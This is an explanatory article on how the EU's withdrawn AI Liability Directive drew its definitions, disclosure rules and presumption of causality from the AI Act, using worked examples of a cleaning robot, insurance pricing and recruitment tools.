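# How the proposed AI Liability Directive was tied to the EU AI Act

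## Why the EU planned a liability law alongside the AI Act

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed the AI Liability Directive (AILD) on 28 September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win damages in national courts. The AILD was a companion to the AI Act, a regulation that the Commission had proposed in April 2021 and that aims to prevent harm by setting duties for those who make and use AI systems. The AILD dealt with compensation once harm had happened, and it took its definitions, its category of high-risk systems and much of its standard of fault from the AI Act. The Commission withdrew the AILD in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's online record of the file.

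### Proving fault when an AI system stands in between

Most claims for damages outside a contract rest on fault. The claimant has to prove that damage occurred, that the defendant did something wrong or negligently failed to act, and that this fault caused the damage. Because the claimant bears this burden of proof, they normally lose if the evidence leaves any of the three points open. Courts usually judge fault by asking what a reasonable person would have done, which is easier when there is a written rule of conduct, such as a traffic rule. The alternative is strict liability, which requires no fault. National laws impose it on the operators of motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants, among others, because they benefit from exposing the public to a risk.

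Fault-based claims become difficult when an AI system stands between a person's conduct and the damage. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the AILD proposal, illustrated this with a company that runs a fleet of autonomous street-cleaning robots, supervised remotely by one employee. A robot fails to recognise a colourful pram parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern and hits it, injuring the baby.

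Many people could have caused the collision. The robot's vision software may have misread the scene. The software supplier may have failed to provide an available update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The employee may have been watching the wrong robot, or a third party may have jammed the sensors. The parents know only that the robot hit the pram, but a fault-based claim requires them to identify a person and show what that person did wrong.

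Even if they manage that, they still have to show that the fault led to the robot's decision to keep moving. This is hard because the robot acts autonomously, so no human chose the movement that did the damage. Its software is also opaque, so even an expert may be unable to reconstruct how it turned a given input into a given output. With access to the robot's logs, an expert might rule out jamming or find that a detection failure came just before the decision to move forward. But the Commission thought it would "likely be impossible" to then establish a clear causal link between a specific input and the harmful output.

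The difficulty does not arise in every case involving AI. If a doctor reads an AI system's suggested diagnosis and then decides on the treatment, the doctor's decision comes directly before the harm, and a court can examine it as it would any other decision. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text of the AILD, left such cases out for that reason.

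The European Commission largely based the directive on a forecast that victims could struggle to prove claims over damage caused by AI. It acknowledged in its impact assessment that most of the systems in question were not yet on the market and that no court cases had yet shown the problem. It relied instead on legal and economic studies and a public consultation. Of the 227 respondents who answered the question, 74% agreed that victims could find it hard to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Only 41% of businesses agreed, while 28% disagreed. More businesses disagreed (45%) than agreed (36%) that it could be hard to link damage by highly autonomous AI to a liable person.

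Liability for fault is mostly a matter of national law, but the Commission justified EU action by pointing to the single market. Without EU rules, courts might adapt existing law case by case and governments might write their own rules, so a company selling across borders would face up to 27 different regimes. The AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans to clarify liability. In a 2020 survey that the Commission cited, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. This projection deserves little weight because most of the products it covered did not exist yet, but it shows that the Commission presented the AILD as a way to spread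 the use of AI as well as to protect victims.

### The AI Act as a preventive law

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which are subject to most of the law's duties, and the third covers systems subject mainly to transparency rules. The law leaves the rest, which is most AI, largely alone.

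A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes, which the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out in the wording adopted in 2024:

- **Regulated products.** The AI is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in machinery, lifts or toys can qualify this way.
- **Listed uses.** The provider intends the system for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating a person's credit and pricing life or health insurance.

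A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The cleaning robot could count as high-risk only by the product route. Avoiding prams is clearly a safety function, so the robot's classification would depend on whether product law required an outside assessment of it. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, narrows this route by excluding AI that serves only convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Safety components of cars and aircraft can be high-risk, but the AI Act's duties for providers and deployers do not apply to them, because separate EU legislation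 governs those vehicles.

Providers and deployers carry most of the duties. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The 2021 and 2022 proposals called this party the "user". In the example, the robot's maker would be the provider and the cleaning company would be the deployer.

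The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The deployer's duties are lighter and concern daily operation. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and monitor how the system runs. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and, where they control the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Several of the things that might have gone wrong with the robot, most obviously an operator not properly watching the fleet, correspond to one of these duties.

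These duties will apply later than the Commission had planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

The 2021 AI Act proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The large language models behind chatbots are one example. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added a chapter that treats these models as components of AI systems and sets separate duties for their providers.

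Public authorities enforce the AI Act. They can investigate, order corrections and impose penalties, but none of this compensates people harmed by an AI system. Nor does the Act give them a right to see the system's technical documentation or logs. Its record-keeping rules exist so that supervisors can check a system, and the European Commission pointed out in its impact assessment that they were not designed to help victims prove a claim. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to fill this gap.

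### Two directives for two kinds of claim

The European Commission proposed the AILD together with a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), which since 1985 has made manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. According to its *Questions and answers on the revision of the Product Liability Directive* (2022), the 1985 rules left it unclear who would be liable for a defective software update or machine learning algorithm. The revised PLD covers all software, including AI systems.

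The two directives would have covered different claims. The table below follows the comparison in the European Commission's *Commission services analysis of the links* (2024), a paper for the member governments.

| | AILD (proposed) | Revised PLD |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of the claim | Fault, as national or EU law defines it | A defect in the product; no fault needed |
| Who can claim | Any victim eligible under national law, including companies and public bodies | Natural persons only |
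| Against whom | Anyone whose fault influenced the AI system: provider, deployer, even a hacker | The manufacturer, or certain other businesses in the supply chain if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| For what damage | Anything national law compensates, including purely economic loss and discrimination | Harm to life, health, property or data, and losses that follow from it; property and data in professional use are largely excluded |

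The AILD would have helped people prove claims they already had, without creating any new right to damages. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed a causal link unless the defendant disproved it.

The PLD would often be the simpler route for the parents of the injured child. They could sue the robot's manufacturer and would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not how the defect arose. If the robot was sound but the cleaning company had left it unsupervised, they would have no claim against the company under the PLD, which does not cover businesses that merely operate a product badly. They would have to prove fault under national law, which the AILD would have made easier. The same would apply to the police if the robot dented one of their cars, because public bodies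 cannot sue under the PLD.

The difference matters even more where nobody is physically hurt. For example, an insurer's AI system might set a discriminatory price for life insurance because its provider trained it on incorrect data. The customer would lose money, but economic loss of this kind is not by itself grounds for a claim under the PLD. The customer would need a fault-based claim against the provider, or against the insurer if the insurer had entered wrong data about the customer. Several of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, mostly risk this kind of harm. For those uses, the PLD is a poor substitute for the AILD, even on a broad reading of its coverage of software.

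### Why the Commission tied the AILD to the AI Act

The European Commission tied the AILD to the AI Act because it saw them as "two sides of the same coin", which would "apply at different moments and reinforce each other" (*Questions & Answers*, 2022). Safety rules reduce the number of accidents but cannot prevent them all, and the AI Act bans only a few uses outright. Some high-risk systems will therefore hurt someone even though they comply with the law, and others will hurt someone because a company did not comply.

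Every safety law leaves some accidents for liability law to deal with, but the more practical argument for planning the two laws together was consistency. If both used the same definitions of AI system, provider and user, a company would not have to work out its position twice. The AI Act also already required certain companies to keep records, so the AI Liability Directive (AILD) could give victims access to those records without requiring new paperwork. The European Commission therefore limited disclosure to high-risk systems in its proposal, because it considered it disproportionate to expect the makers of lower-risk AI to document their work to the same level. As a result, people harmed by other systems could have used the AILD's presumption of a causal link in some cases, but would have had no right under it to the evidence.

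The Commission also argued that the directive would give companies another incentive to follow the AI Act. A company that ignored the Act would risk a fine and would also find it harder to defend itself in court, because its breach could trigger the rules that made claims easier to prove. Victims would help to enforce the Act by suing. The Commission had made the same point in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, where it concluded that only the Act and future liability rules together could fully deal with the problems it had identified.

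The European Commission was fairly cautious about the strength of this incentive, writing in its impact assessment for the AILD that liability rules "may provide some additional incentive" to comply. It also recognised that a presumption based on a breach of the AI Act helps only victims who can prove the breach. Proof is feasible where the breach is visible from outside, for instance when a deployer uses a system in conditions the instructions rule out. It is much harder where the fault lies in the training data, so the pressure on providers would have depended heavily on how willing courts were to order disclosure.

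The legal scholar Philipp Hacker criticised the Commission's "half-hearted approach" but still described the liability proposals and the AI Act as "inherently intertwined" (Hacker, 2022, *The European AI Liability Directives*).

In October 2020 the Parliament had asked for a stronger rule, strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission, facing opposition from business and noting that few such products were widely available yet, left the question for a later review.

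Timing was a further problem because the AI Act was itself only a proposal in September 2022. The AILD cited it in square brackets, with blanks for the regulation's number. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating what counted as an AI system, which uses were high-risk and what providers had to do, and they did not adopt the Act until June 2024. Any change to these points could also change who could obtain evidence under the AILD and which breaches would help a claimant, even if the directive's text stayed the same.

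## How a breach of the AI Act would have helped a claimant

The AILD offered claimants two kinds of help, disclosure orders and the presumption of a causal link, and both relied on the AI Act.

A life insurance case in the European Commission's *Commission services analysis* (2024) shows how the proposed directive and the AI Act would have worked together. In this case, a high-risk AI system sets a discriminatory premium for a customer. She would sue the system's provider over incorrect training data, or the insurer, as deployer (the "user" in the 2022 text), over incorrect data it had entered about her.

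### The borrowed definitions

Article 2 of the Commission's 2022 proposal took its definitions of an AI system, a high-risk AI system, a provider and a user from the AI Act. The AI Act would therefore have determined whether a claimant could demand evidence, and from which companies.

The proposal covered fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce an output when it should have. In the insurance case, the output is the premium. For the cleaning robot that hit the pram, the missing output may be a command to stop. The injured person could sue, as could an heir or insurer who had taken over the claim, or someone acting for a group of victims. Group claims would suit discriminatory pricing, where one customer's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

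The Commission's example may not fit this definition. The Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024) collects the views of 14 governments on a version of the proposal that the Commission had updated in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. The Netherlands asked whether a claim would still qualify if the claimant had a contract with the defendant. A customer who has bought a policy has a contract with her insurer, though not with the system's provider. Czechia asked whether liability for discrimination depends on fault. If it is strict, the AILD would not have applied.

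### Getting hold of the evidence

The customer knows what she has to pay, but she cannot see the training data or the information that the insurer entered. Article 3 would have let her ask the provider or the insurer for evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before she sued anyone, provided she presented facts and evidence that made a claim plausible. Once she had sued, she could also have obtained evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

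Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence only about high-risk systems, and only from providers, users and others with a provider's duties, because the AI Act already required them to keep records. An order could have covered only what the claim needed, such as the parts of a data set that would show a breach of the AI Act. Courts would also have had to protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who could read a document or attend a hearing.

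Hacker welcomed the power to order disclosure before a lawsuit, which would help victims decide whether to sue and would discourage claims without merit. But he thought the plausibility test was too demanding. EU discrimination law already requires claimants to present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the defendant, and even this is often too hard for them. The insurance customer might not know what other people pay. Hacker proposed that claimants should only have to show damage and the involvement of an AI system, unless they competed with the defendant.

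Hacker also pointed out that courts could have ordered a company to disclose only evidence "at its disposal", so a provider that had ignored the AI Act and never documented its training data might have had nothing to hand over. He wanted the rule to cover any evidence that the company had a legal duty to keep, even if the company had to create it afterwards. The Commission expected disclosure to encourage good record-keeping, but Article 3 as drafted could have left a company with no records better off than one that had kept them properly.

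Under Article 3(5), if a defendant defied a court order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if a provider refused to hand over its records on the training data, the court would have presumed that the data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria unless the provider proved otherwise. The Commission preferred this to relying only on other means of enforcement, which could delay the case and add to its cost.

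This presumption of non-compliance would not have applied merely because a company refused the customer's private request, or because a company she was not suing defied a court order. Austria pointed out in its comments to the Council of the European Union that the presumption also seemed to leave out a company that defied an order before the lawsuit and became the defendant later. The customer would apparently have had to obtain a second order after suing.

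### What the court would have presumed

A fault can only cause damage through an AI system in two steps: the fault influences the system's output, and the output causes the damage. Article 4 would have required courts to presume the first step if three conditions were met:

- **Fault.** The defendant, or someone for whom it was responsible, breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it under Article 3(5).
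- **Likely influence.** In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault influenced the output, or the failure to produce one.
- **Damage from the output.** The claimant proved that the output, or its absence, caused the damage.

A breach of the AI Act would itself have been the fault, rather than grounds for presuming fault. The claimant would have had to prove the breach unless the defendant had defied a disclosure order. Czechia asked whether the claimant would have to prove fault separately. The wording of Article 4(1) suggests not, because it describes the fault as "consisting in" the breach. But the question was reasonable, because the proposal otherwise left the conditions for fault to national law.

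In the claim against the provider, the customer would first show that the training data did not meet the AI Act's standard. Incorrect data are reasonably likely to affect the prices a system sets, so the court would presume that they affected hers. She would not have to reconstruct how the system turned the data into a premium, which may be impossible for an outsider. She would still have to prove that the premium caused her loss, but this should be fairly easy if she paid it.

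Proving that the AI's output caused the damage can be much harder when a machine causes an accident. In its comments to the Council of the European Union, the Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The AI may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised it but the steering failed. The claimant would have to show that the AI was the problem before the presumption could apply. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to cover the whole link from the fault to the damage. Czechia did not understand why a claimant had to prove that the output caused the damage in order to have the link between the fault and the output presumed. Removing that condition alone would have achieved little, because the claimant would still have needed to prove that the output caused the damage to win.

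### Why missing paperwork would not count

The first two conditions would have excluded breaches that had nothing to do with the harm. The Commission's example was a provider that fails to file required documents with the authorities. That duty is not directly intended to prevent physical injury, and a missing file is not reasonably likely to have changed what the system did. By contrast, if someone runs a system outside its permitted area and the damage happens there, the fault probably influenced the output.

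Other cases are less clear, because a rule may serve several purposes. France feared that courts would spend their time debating the theoretical aim of each rule, and that victims would not know in advance which breaches could help them. The insurance customer could have argued that standards for training data exist partly to prevent discrimination. This would have been a good argument, since the AILD's definition of a duty of care expressly included rules that protect fundamental rights.

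Belgium objected that the condition was stricter than its own law, under which breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault whether or not the rule protects the victim's interests. But Article 1(4) of the AILD allowed countries to keep rules more favourable to claimants.

### The breaches that counted

Article 4 listed the relevant failures for high-risk systems. The article numbers below come from the 2021 AI Act proposal, and the last column applies each failure to the insurance case.

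| Defendant | Failure | AI Act duty | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, validation or test data do not meet the quality criteria | Article 10(2) to (4) | The training data contain errors about one group of customers |
| Provider | The design does not meet the transparency requirements | Article 13 | The insurer cannot interpret the premiums properly |
| Provider | The design does not allow effective human oversight | Article 14 | The insurer's staff have no way to override a premium |
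| Provider | Accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity is inadequate for the intended purpose | Articles 15 and 16(a) | The system often misjudges risk for older customers |
| Provider | No immediate action to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaches the requirements | Articles 16(g) and 21 | The provider learns of the discrimination and does nothing |
| User | Does not follow the instructions when using or monitoring the system, or does not suspend it when necessary | Article 29 | The insurer prices policies that the instructions exclude |
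| User | Enters data under its control that are not relevant to the system's purpose | Article 29(3) | The insurer enters information that has no bearing on life insurance |

The court would also have had to consider the provider's risk management when judging whether the provider had met its duties. The Commission added this because outsiders may struggle to prove a provider's breach. Records might show, for instance, that the provider had noticed errors in the data and decided not to correct them. They could also help a provider that had tested its data carefully and acted on the results.

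A claim against the provider of a high-risk system could meet the first condition only through one of the five listed failures. Belgium asked the Council of the European Union why providers should have this protection when deployers did not. Czechia doubted that the restriction was appropriate, since claims involving lower-risk systems faced no such restriction.

The Commission gave a reason in the proposal's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles. The AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems, so national law generally cannot demand more of their providers, and a claimant should not be able to rely on a stricter national standard. Article 29(2) of the AI Act proposal left users' other duties under EU and national law in place, so a user could also be at fault for breaching one of those duties.

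This explains why the list left out national duties, but not why it left out some duties in the AI Act itself. For example, the court was to take risk management into account, but failing to do it was not one of the five breaches. Oddly, the closed list also limited a customer suing the provider of a high-risk system to five categories of breach, when she could have relied on any suitable duty of care against the provider of a lower-risk system.

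The open list for users would have mattered in the claim against the insurer. Article 4(3) mentioned irrelevant input data, but the data in the Commission's example were incorrect, and a wrong date of birth is still relevant to life insurance. The customer could have argued that the insurer had ignored instructions about input quality, or that its carelessness breached a duty under national law.

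### Failing to monitor the system

Belgium thought the presumption would do little for victims when the user's fault was a failure to monitor. Monitoring normally starts after the system has produced an output, so the user could easily rebut the presumption by showing that proper monitoring would not have changed that output. Belgium would have preferred a presumption that the output caused the damage.

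The objection is convincing when only one output matters. If the insurer's staff overlook the customer's inflated premium, their inattention did not cause the system to set it. But the system sets many premiums. If proper monitoring of earlier ones would have revealed the discrimination, the insurer should have suspended the system before the customer applied. Its failure to monitor would then have influenced her premium.

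### Exceptions and rebuttal

Under Article 4(4), the presumption would not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link between fault and output. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to keep and disclose records.

It also meant that the AI Act's record-keeping rules could work against the claimant. If the provider handed over its training data, it could argue that the customer should now hire an expert and prove her case. In their comments to the Council of the European Union, several governments saw this problem:

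- Austria asked whether disclosing the evidence would end the presumption.
- France worried about claimants whose expert report turned out to be inconclusive, because they would have neither proof nor a presumption.
- The Netherlands wanted to delete the exception, along with the separate rule for lower-risk systems, because the two would "almost completely undermine" the presumption and lead to long disputes about whether it applied.

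The text gave the customer some protection against the outcome France feared. The evidence and expertise had to be sufficient to prove the link, and an inconclusive report would suggest they were not. But she might have learned this only after paying for the report.

A different exception, in Article 4(6), protected people who used AI privately. The presumption would have applied to them only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they had the duty and the ability to do so. The exception would have covered someone who simply switched on a robot vacuum cleaner for its intended purpose, but perhaps not someone who ignored the instructions about where to use it.

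The defendant could overturn the presumption, most obviously by proving that the damage must have had some other cause. The provider in the insurance case might rerun the system with corrected training data. If the customer's premium stayed the same, the errors in the original data would not explain her loss.

### If the customer wanted car insurance

The customer would have been in a weaker position if the same thing had happened with car insurance. The only insurance pricing on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses is for life and health insurance. For the car insurance case, the European Commission assumed that the system's provider had failed to train it on relevant data and that national law treated this as negligent. On those assumptions, the customer could still have used the AILD to support her claim, but it would have helped her less.

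The claimant could not have obtained a disclosure order under Article 3. She might have obtained one under national law, as is possible in France and Sweden, but otherwise she would have had to prove the provider's negligence without seeing the training data. She also could not have relied on the presumption of non-compliance, since it depended on an order under the AILD.

If the claimant proved negligence, Article 4(5) would have allowed the presumption of causality only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for her to prove the causal link herself. The court would consider features such as the system's autonomy and opacity, which she would not have to explain. Poland considered the test vague. It was unclear whether courts should apply an objective standard or consider the particular claimant's situation, and courts in different countries might reach different results. The loss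 could be the same as with life insurance despite the different rules, which contributed to a wider objection to using the AI Act's risk classes in liability law.

### When a person approves the output

In either insurance case, if an employee approved each premium before the customer saw it, the claim could have fallen outside the AILD. Recital 15 excluded damage that followed from a human assessment and decision when the AI system only provided information or advice, as with the doctor who considers a suggested diagnosis.

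Hacker argued that the exclusion would invite companies to have employees "rubberstamp" what their systems produced. Even when a company is not trying to avoid liability, people who check AI decisions may trust them too readily, although the evidence on how strongly they do so is mixed. Many important decisions already pass through human review. The AI Act requires providers to make human oversight of high-risk systems possible, so complying with it could have excluded a system from the AILD, which was meant to support the Act. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and a customer who used this right might have lost the AILD's help.

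Hacker also rejected the Commission's view that causation is no harder to prove once a human has made the final decision. The claimant may have to show that the employee should have distrusted the system and overridden it, which is difficult if the system is complex. He wanted the Commission to delete the exclusion from recital 15. Belgium quoted his criticism in its comments to the Council of the European Union and wanted the directive to cover damage caused by people who follow AI advice.

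The recital might have been less damaging in practice than its critics feared. It referred to a human *assessment*, and an employee who approves every premium without looking at it has not made one. Hacker noted that courts and data protection authorities already take a similar approach to automated decisions, treating a decision as human only if a person was substantially involved. But the customer would probably have needed evidence from inside the insurance company to show how closely its employee had checked the premium.

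## What the final AI Act changed, and the case for widening the link

Work on the AILD paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. On 24 July 2024, six weeks after the AI Act was signed, the Commission's staff sent the member governments a version of the AILD that referred to the final law. In a companion paper, they reviewed the duties added to the AI Act during negotiations and asked which of them should help claimants. They took no position on whether the AILD needed to change.

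### The updated text

Most of the edits in the European Commission's update were clerical. "User" became "deployer", as in the final AI Act, and many article numbers changed. The deployer's duties, for example, moved from Article 29 of the AI Act proposal to Article 26 of the final Act. Austria told the Council of the European Union that there were "only minimal changes" to definitions and references, plus one addition. That describes the drafting fairly, but two of the edits concerned what a claimant would have to prove against a deployer.

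One change concerned input data, which now had to be "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant, as in the final AI Act. Suppose an employer gives a recruitment system the files of its best engineers, nearly all of whom are men, as examples of what it wants. The files are relevant, but they do not represent the people who could do the job. Only the new wording clearly covers this. It would not have helped the life insurance customer whose insurer got her date of birth wrong, because an error about one person is not a problem of representativeness.

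The other edit made failure to monitor the system, or to suspend it when appropriate, a separate item. The 2022 text had combined this with failure to follow the instructions for use. The practical difference is small, since the AI Act requires deployers to base their monitoring on those instructions. Belgium's objection that monitoring usually comes too late to change an output applied equally to both versions.

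The AILD's effect also changed in places where its wording barely did, because the AI Act provisions it referred to had changed. For example, the AILD treated anyone who takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act as a provider. In the final Act, this includes a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used a general chatbot to sort job applications could therefore have become a provider, subject to the list of possible breaches that applied to providers.

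### A smaller high-risk category

The AILD still took its definition of a high-risk system from the AI Act, which had narrowed the category. In the 2021 proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The final Act added an exemption in Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk. Like the car insurance customer, people harmed by an exempt system would have had no right to request disclosure under the AILD.

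A program that puts CVs into a standard format might qualify for the exemption, because this is a narrow procedural task. If it drops a candidate's degree and the recruiter's search then misses her, she may miss out on a job because of the program's output, but the AILD would not have let her demand its logs. A system that ranks the candidates could not qualify, because it profiles people.

The Netherlands asked the Council of the European Union whether courts would always have to follow the provider's assessment, or whether a claimant could show that it was wrong. It thought the claimant would first have to ask the market surveillance authority to look into the assessment. The text of the AILD supports letting her challenge it in court, because it covered systems that are high-risk under Article 6, whatever their providers have concluded. But she could have used the AILD to obtain the provider's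 written assessment only if the system was high-risk, which is what she would be trying to prove. A separate right to see the assessment would have solved this, but neither version of the AILD contained one.

### Testing the new duties

The companion paper, the European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), applied the AILD's own condition to assess whether Article 4 of the AILD should mention each new duty. The condition was that the duty be "directly intended to protect against the damage" a claimant might suffer.

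The answer mattered most for providers of high-risk systems, because the list of breaches that applied to them was closed. For deployers, a court could have accepted a new duty without an amendment.

The case for inclusion is strongest for human oversight. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission's staff noted that a properly trained person is more likely to know when to intervene, and could prevent harm if they have the authority to suspend the system. These points support including the duty, but even if listed, it would still have faced the problem that Belgium saw with monitoring.

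Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns of a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The investigation protects future victims fairly directly, since a fault that nobody looks for will probably recur. Failing to inform the authorities is closer to the paperwork failures that the Commission had deliberately excluded. The July text covered a provider's failure to take corrective action but not its failure to investigate, so a provider that avoided finding out what was wrong might have been harder to sue.

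Article 27 also requires certain deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would cover the insurer in the earlier example, but not most private employers. If the insurer had skipped the assessment, the customer would have needed to show that a proper one would probably have led the insurer to price her policy differently.

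The AI literacy duty is the hardest to connect to a particular injury. Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Poor training might explain a mistake, but a claimant would usually do better to rely on the mistake itself.

France named all four duties as candidates for the AILD's lists. It also named the duties to monitor a system and to correct a faulty one, both of which the July text already covered.

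### The missing model developer

The largest gap concerned general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Under the AI Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, while the language model inside it is not. The AILD dealt with damage caused by AI systems, and neither version mentioned GPAI models in its articles.

The AI Act places two sets of duties on the providers of these models:

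- **All GPAI models (Article 53).** The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that want to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.
- **GPAI models with systemic risk (Article 55).** The provider must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce risks that could spread across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

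The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links between the proposal for AI Liability* (2024) stated that the AILD would apply to systems built on GPAI models. A victim could use it against the model's provider if the provider's fault had influenced the system. But in the companion paper, the Commission described the duties in Articles 53 and 55 as "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm". Together, the two papers suggest that a victim could have sued a model's provider, but not for breaching the duties that the AI Act had just created for providers. She would have needed to rely on another duty, most likely one under her country's general negligence law.

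The description fits some of the duties better than others. The copyright policy protects identifiable people, those whose work a model might reproduce. It is less clear whether the description fits the duties on systemic risk. The AI Act defines such risk partly by its effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and a rule against widespread harm also protects each person who might suffer it, just as a speed limit protects the individual pedestrian. But the AILD required the duty to be *directly* intended to protect against the damage, and a developer could argue that a duty to manage risks at EU level is not owed to any individual. Without an amendment, courts would have had to settle this.

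France told the Council of the European Union that the AI Act now imposed substantial duties on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, and questioned the relevance of a directive that did not cover them. It suggested considering how the presumption of causality should apply when such providers breached Article 55. But France wanted the negotiations to stop altogether, so it was not quite asking for a wider directive.

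The gap would hardly matter for some injuries, because the revised PLD also covers GPAI models. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system built on such a model makes a smartphone battery explode. The injured owner could claim against the model's manufacturer without explaining the system's output. The gap would matter more where the harm is purely economic loss or discrimination, which the PLD does not cover. The Commission's staff described a tool that wrongly concludes that a student used AI to write a paper, and a bank's fraud detection system that wrongly flags a customer. A badly trained model could cause both errors. Only the student could have used the AILD to request evidence, because the AI Act lists the detection of cheating as a high-risk use and exempts fraud detection.

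### A recruitment chatbot built on someone else's model

The companion paper's example of a high-risk system built on a GPAI model is a search tool that recruiters use through a chatbot. Suppose the model associates engineering with men, so the tool leaves a qualified woman out of its results and she never gets an interview. Under the July text, she would have had three possible defendants.

| Defendant | Possible breach | Evidence available through the AILD |
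|---|---|---|
| Employer (deployer) | Ignoring the instructions, entering unrepresentative data, failing to monitor, or breaching another protective duty | Records the employer holds, such as logs |
| Chatbot company (provider of the system) | One of the five listed breaches, such as poor data or inadequate accuracy | Its technical documentation, including what the model's developer gave it |
| Model developer (provider of the GPAI model) | Negligence under national law; Articles 53 and 55 only if a court disagreed with the Commission's staff | Uncertain |

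The employer may have done nothing wrong. It would also have had some difficulty arguing that a human decision took the case outside the AILD, because the recruiter never saw the woman's name and so never assessed her.

The chatbot company is the most promising defendant. It has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems even though it did not train the model, and the European Commission pointed out that the AI Act entitles it to information from the developer for this purpose. If the company never checked whether its tool treated men and women alike, the applicant would have a good case. If it tested the tool carefully and the bias came from the model itself, it might have met its own duties, and she would have to turn to the developer.

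She could do so, on the Commission staff's reading, if she could prove negligence. Courts have little guidance on how carefully a reasonable developer would train a model that other companies might use for almost anything. But the closed list would not have protected the developer, because it applied only to providers of high-risk *systems*, so the developer could have faced a more open-ended standard than the chatbot company even though it was further from the harm.

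Her access to the developer's records is harder to determine. Article 3 of the AILD allowed orders against "a provider", as the AI Act defines the term, and the Act's final definition includes companies that develop GPAI models. Read literally, the July text would have let a court order the developer to disclose evidence. But the explanatory memorandum still referred to "the provider of an AI system", and France assumed that model providers were not covered. An order also had to concern a specific high-risk system, and a developer might have detailed records about its model but none about the chatbot.

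If France was right, the applicant would have depended on whatever the developer had passed on to the chatbot company. A developer that passed on nothing would have breached Article 53, but the applicant would still have had no records. The court also could not have presumed the developer's fault under the AILD, because there would have been no disclosure order for the developer to disobey.

The AI Act's new right to an explanation, in Article 86, would have helped her a little. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer for the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An answer might have made her claim plausible enough for a disclosure order, but it would not have covered how the model processed her details. She would also have had to know that there had been a decision about her, and a person who never hears from a recruiter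 may not realize that.

### Hacker's case for a wider directive

In September 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service published *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, a second impact assessment that Philipp Hacker wrote at the request of the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Hacker criticised the Commission for considering too few options and for abridging its analysis of costs and benefits, especially those of strict liability. He recommended extending the proposed AI Liability Directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" AI systems and software, and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

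The high-impact category would have included general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, according to *Tackling AI liability*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the study. It would also have covered self-driving cars and other transport systems, according to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*. The AI Act largely leaves these transport systems to separate legislation.

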